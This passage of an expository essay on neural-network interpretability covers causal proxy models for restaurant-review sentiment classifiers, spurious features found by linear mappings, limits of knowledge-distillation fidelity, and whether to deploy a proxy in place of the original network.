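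They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm uses one variable for the order of the names. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer mapping fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, so the fit alone does not explain how the model does the task.

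Allowing only simple mappings does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear mappings can find features that the network does not use. Linear mappings are popular because many researchers think that networks store concepts as directions, and in these experiments the quality of the linear fit roughly followed the model's own progress. The paper's thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. It adds one unit that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear mapping can combine this unit with the direction that controls whether verbs are singular or plural. Replacing the combined feature's value with its value from another sentence then changes the verb according to the gender of that sentence's subject, as if the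 model had a rule linking verbs to gender.

The problem also arises for hypotheses that researchers take seriously. One is that Llama 3.1 8B, when adding 27 and 64, stores whether the last digits produce a carry. Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace where substituting the values from 18 + 11, which has no carry, could change the answer from 91 to 81. But when they deleted that subspace, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, which suggests that it hardly needed the supposed carry. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

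A search for the service in N could go wrong in the same way, by combining a direction that records the service but doesn't affect ratings with one that changes ratings for any reason. N's ratings show that it responds to the service, but that response may not depend on the combined direction.

A reasonable reply to these objections is that the theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. A mapping that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with another set. They conclude that generalisation should be an important part of such analyses.

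In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever a suitable mapping exists, however contrived, because the mapping gives control over the network. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. They think a good explanation should help predict what the network will do with untested inputs. They cite work in which locating a variable for comparing numbers helped predict how a model would handle prices in an unfamiliar currency.

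This standard is sensible, and it distinguishes the two small networks. If the food can also be "average", with a value of 0.5, P outputs 2 stars with bad service and 3 with good. The lookup network has no unit for average food, so describing it as adding up opinions doesn't help predict its output. A search for BERT's service direction would need a similar test on unfamiliar kinds of review. It should also include a network with random weights as a control, and a check that deleting the direction weakens N's response to the service.

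### How well other imitators match their models

P and N may also agree on familiar reviews but disagree on others. Research on distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs, gives some idea of how closely one network can be expected to imitate another.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a student network to copy a teacher with the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible. For small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the student eventually matched the teacher's answer on over 99 per cent of test images. For a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, agreement on new images stayed below 80 per cent, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data. Agreement was also low for networks that classify the sentiment of film reviews.

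The main obstacle was optimisation. In a simplified experiment, the student agreed with the teacher on only 79 per cent of the images it had trained on, and training it nearly 17 times as long raised this to 83 per cent. Agreement rose to nearly 100 per cent when the student started close to the teacher, with initial weights that mixed at least 37.5 per cent of the teacher's weights with random ones.

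This favors causal proxies, because P starts with all of N's weights, so its outputs on ordinary reviews are likely to stay close to N's. The advantage is smaller for the counterfactual outputs, because training has to move P away from those weights. They minimize the mimic loss perfectly, but the failure of the untrained copy shows that they do poorly on the counterfactual loss.

They also compared students that started from the same random weights as the teacher with students that did not. In the first part of the network, the internal values of students with the teacher's starting weights ended up slightly more similar to the teacher's (0.951, compared with 0.939 for the other students, where 1 is identical). But both groups gave the same answers as the teacher about 77 per cent of the time. Measuring how similar two networks' outputs are is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how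 similar they are inside, and vice versa.

Stanton and colleagues also compared each student with a student of a different, independently trained teacher. The other teacher's student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the first teacher's own student did, because all the networks were good at the task. P and N could likewise agree only because both are good at rating reviews. Wu and colleagues report how well each rates reviews, but two classifiers with equal scores can still disagree often. If each is right 70 per cent of the time, they could disagree on as many as 60 per cent of reviews.

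More recent studies have found similar results. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students never agreed completely with the teacher, although those that agreed more also gained more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher.

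Researchers can also make an imitator by simplifying the original network directly, instead of training a student to copy it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using small language models trained on nested brackets. The task is to close each bracket with the matching type, as in "([])[]". The models appeared to track how deeply each bracket was nested, then find the most recent open bracket at the right depth.

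The researchers compressed the vectors that the second layer uses to refer to earlier input, keeping only their most important dimensions. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Someone who studied only the simplified model would therefore have underestimated how well the original handles unfamiliar arrangements.

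A different simplification, which forced the second layer to attend to a single earlier bracket instead of spreading its attention, had the opposite fault. It was accurate except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better than the original, which scored about 75 per cent. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when models trained to complete Java code were tested on other languages. The gaps were larger when a prediction depended on using one feature precisely, as bracket matching does.

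*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple example of how such a gap can arise. Its network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The network could still identify the easy feature perfectly with only the two most prominent dimensions of its internal values, but it was at chance on the hard feature until it had at least four dimensions.

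These simplified models leave the rest of the network unchanged, so they are closer to their originals than a retrained proxy is, but they still diverge from them on unfamiliar inputs. The tests of causal proxies have been easier, because the training and test reviews come from the same collection. Their performance on hotel reviews, or on much longer restaurant reviews, is unknown.

### Deploying the proxy instead

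Wu and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by replacing N with P. If P rates the reviews, then P is the network that people want explained, and its service units are part of the mechanism that produces the ratings.

Replacing the original classifier with the proxy P is practical only if P does the task as well, and the proxies' macro-F1 scores are close to the originals'. BERT scores 0.70. Its hidden-state proxy scores 0.69 when trained on human-edited pairs and 0.66 when trained on matched reviews, while its input-based proxy trained on matched reviews also scores 0.70. For the other three classifiers, the hidden-state proxies trained on human edits score between 0.01 lower and 0.03 higher than the originals.

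P must also explain its own behavior. To measure this, Wu and colleagues replace N with P in the usual test. The reference effect is then P(x~) − P(x), and the estimate is P's counterfactual output minus P(x). Since P(x) cancels, the error is the distance between P's output on the edited review and its output on the original review with a token or a swap. The table gives the L2 errors for explaining N and then P.

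| Proxy and training pairs | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-based, matched | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.66, 0.66 |
| Hidden-state, matched | 0.60, 0.52 | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.51, 0.41 | 0.64, 0.41 |
| Input-based, human | 0.45, 0.42 | 0.46, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.38 | 0.52, 0.46 |
| Hidden-state, human | 0.45, 0.38 | 0.47, 0.37 | 0.41, 0.36 | 0.54, 0.42 |

Wu and colleagues write that both kinds of proxy explain themselves better than they explain N. This is true of three rows, but the input-based proxy trained on matched reviews shows no gain. That would make sense if, without a token, this proxy gives almost exactly N's ratings, because explaining P would then be the same task as explaining N.

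The hidden-state proxy's design may explain why it gains more. When P processes an edited review that praises the service, the praise should affect the rating through the service units. A swap changes the same units, so both outputs depend on the same later steps. In an input-based proxy, the token can affect the rating through steps that are never used for ordinary reviews. Wu and colleagues also take the larger gain as a sign that interchange training localises the concepts.

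But smaller effects alone can lower the L2 error, so a low self-explanation error is not always a good sign. A network that gave every review three stars would have no self-explanation error, because every effect and every estimate would be zero. Smaller effects may explain part of the gain with matched reviews, where the directions of the hidden-state proxy's estimates were no better for P itself than for N. The cosine distance, which ignores size, was 0.45 for both N and P with BERT, and 0.47 for N and 0.48 for P with RoBERTa. With human edits, RoBERTa's cosine distance fell from 0.39 to 0.29, which is a more convincing improvement.

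### What the service units contain

Even when P is the network in use, calling a block of units "service" does not ensure that it holds only the service. Wu and colleagues checked this with integrated gradients, a method that assigns each word a share of the output. It moves step by step from a blank text to the real one and averages how sensitive the output is to each word along the way. They restricted the calculation to influence that passes through one concept's units H:

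sensitivity through H = (∂P/∂H) · (∂H/∂x)

The first factor is how strongly the rating depends on the units, and the second is how strongly the units depend on the words.

In the paper's example review, a diner complains that the music was too loud and the decorations tasteless, but praises the friendly waiters and delicious pasta. The next table gives the score for each concept in four versions of BERT. A positive score counts towards a favourable rating.

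| Version | Ambiance | Food | Noise | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | +0.03 | +0.11 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Trained without the interchange loss | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.16 |
| Trained without the probe loss | −0.24 | +1.11 | −0.98 | +1.16 |
| Full hidden-state proxy | −0.61 | −0.88 | −1.34 | +1.75 |

The version trained without the probe loss gives all four concepts scores with the right sign. In its noise units, "loud" counts most against a good rating, and in its service units, "friendly" and "waiter" count most in favour. The version trained without the interchange loss gives the noise a positive score, although the music was too loud. N's row is uninformative because the blocks have no special meaning in N.

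But the version with the right signs also attributes "delicious" to the service. Its service units evidently respond to praise for the pasta, perhaps because good food and good service tend to occur together in the training reviews. If this review were the source for a swap, the swap could also transfer some of the praise for the food and inflate the estimated effect. Knowing which units to inspect makes such errors easier to find, and Wu and colleagues suggest that users could look for them when debugging a model.

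The full proxy, the version Wu and colleagues recommend, gives the food a score of −0.88, even though the review calls the pasta delicious. They do not measure how often such mistakes occur, and one review is not enough to tell, but this example shows that the labels on the units need checking.

In a second experiment, on the whole test set, Wu and colleagues replaced the food units with those from reviews that give no opinion on the food, to remove the food's influence on the rating. The correlation between the food label and the predicted sentiment fell by 57.5 per cent, and the correlations for other concepts changed too. The food units clearly matter a great deal, but the result is hard to interpret beyond that. Even if the units separated the concepts perfectly, some correlation with food would remain, because restaurants with good food often have good service. The other correlations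 could also change, because removing one influence on the rating changes the relative weight of the rest.

### What replacement solves

If P replaces N, the same network makes the decisions and explains them, so it no longer matters whether P works as N did. Researchers can also intervene directly on P's service units, inspect which words affect them, and retrain P if they find a fault. None of this is possible with an input-based proxy, because it has no designated units. The hidden-state proxy is therefore the better replacement, even though the two explain N about equally well.

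Replacing N with the proxy does not help explain decisions that N has already made. A restaurant owner who wants to know why N gave a review two stars last year still needs an explanation of N. Replacement also requires permission to change the deployed system, which an outside auditor would not normally have.

Pair error also remains. P learned its response to "service to good" from approximate counterfactuals, and the self-explanation test compares that response with P's output on other approximate counterfactuals, but the owner wants P's output on the true counterfactual, x*. If editors always describe good service as outstanding, P can explain itself with no measured error and still overstate the effect of good service on its own rating.
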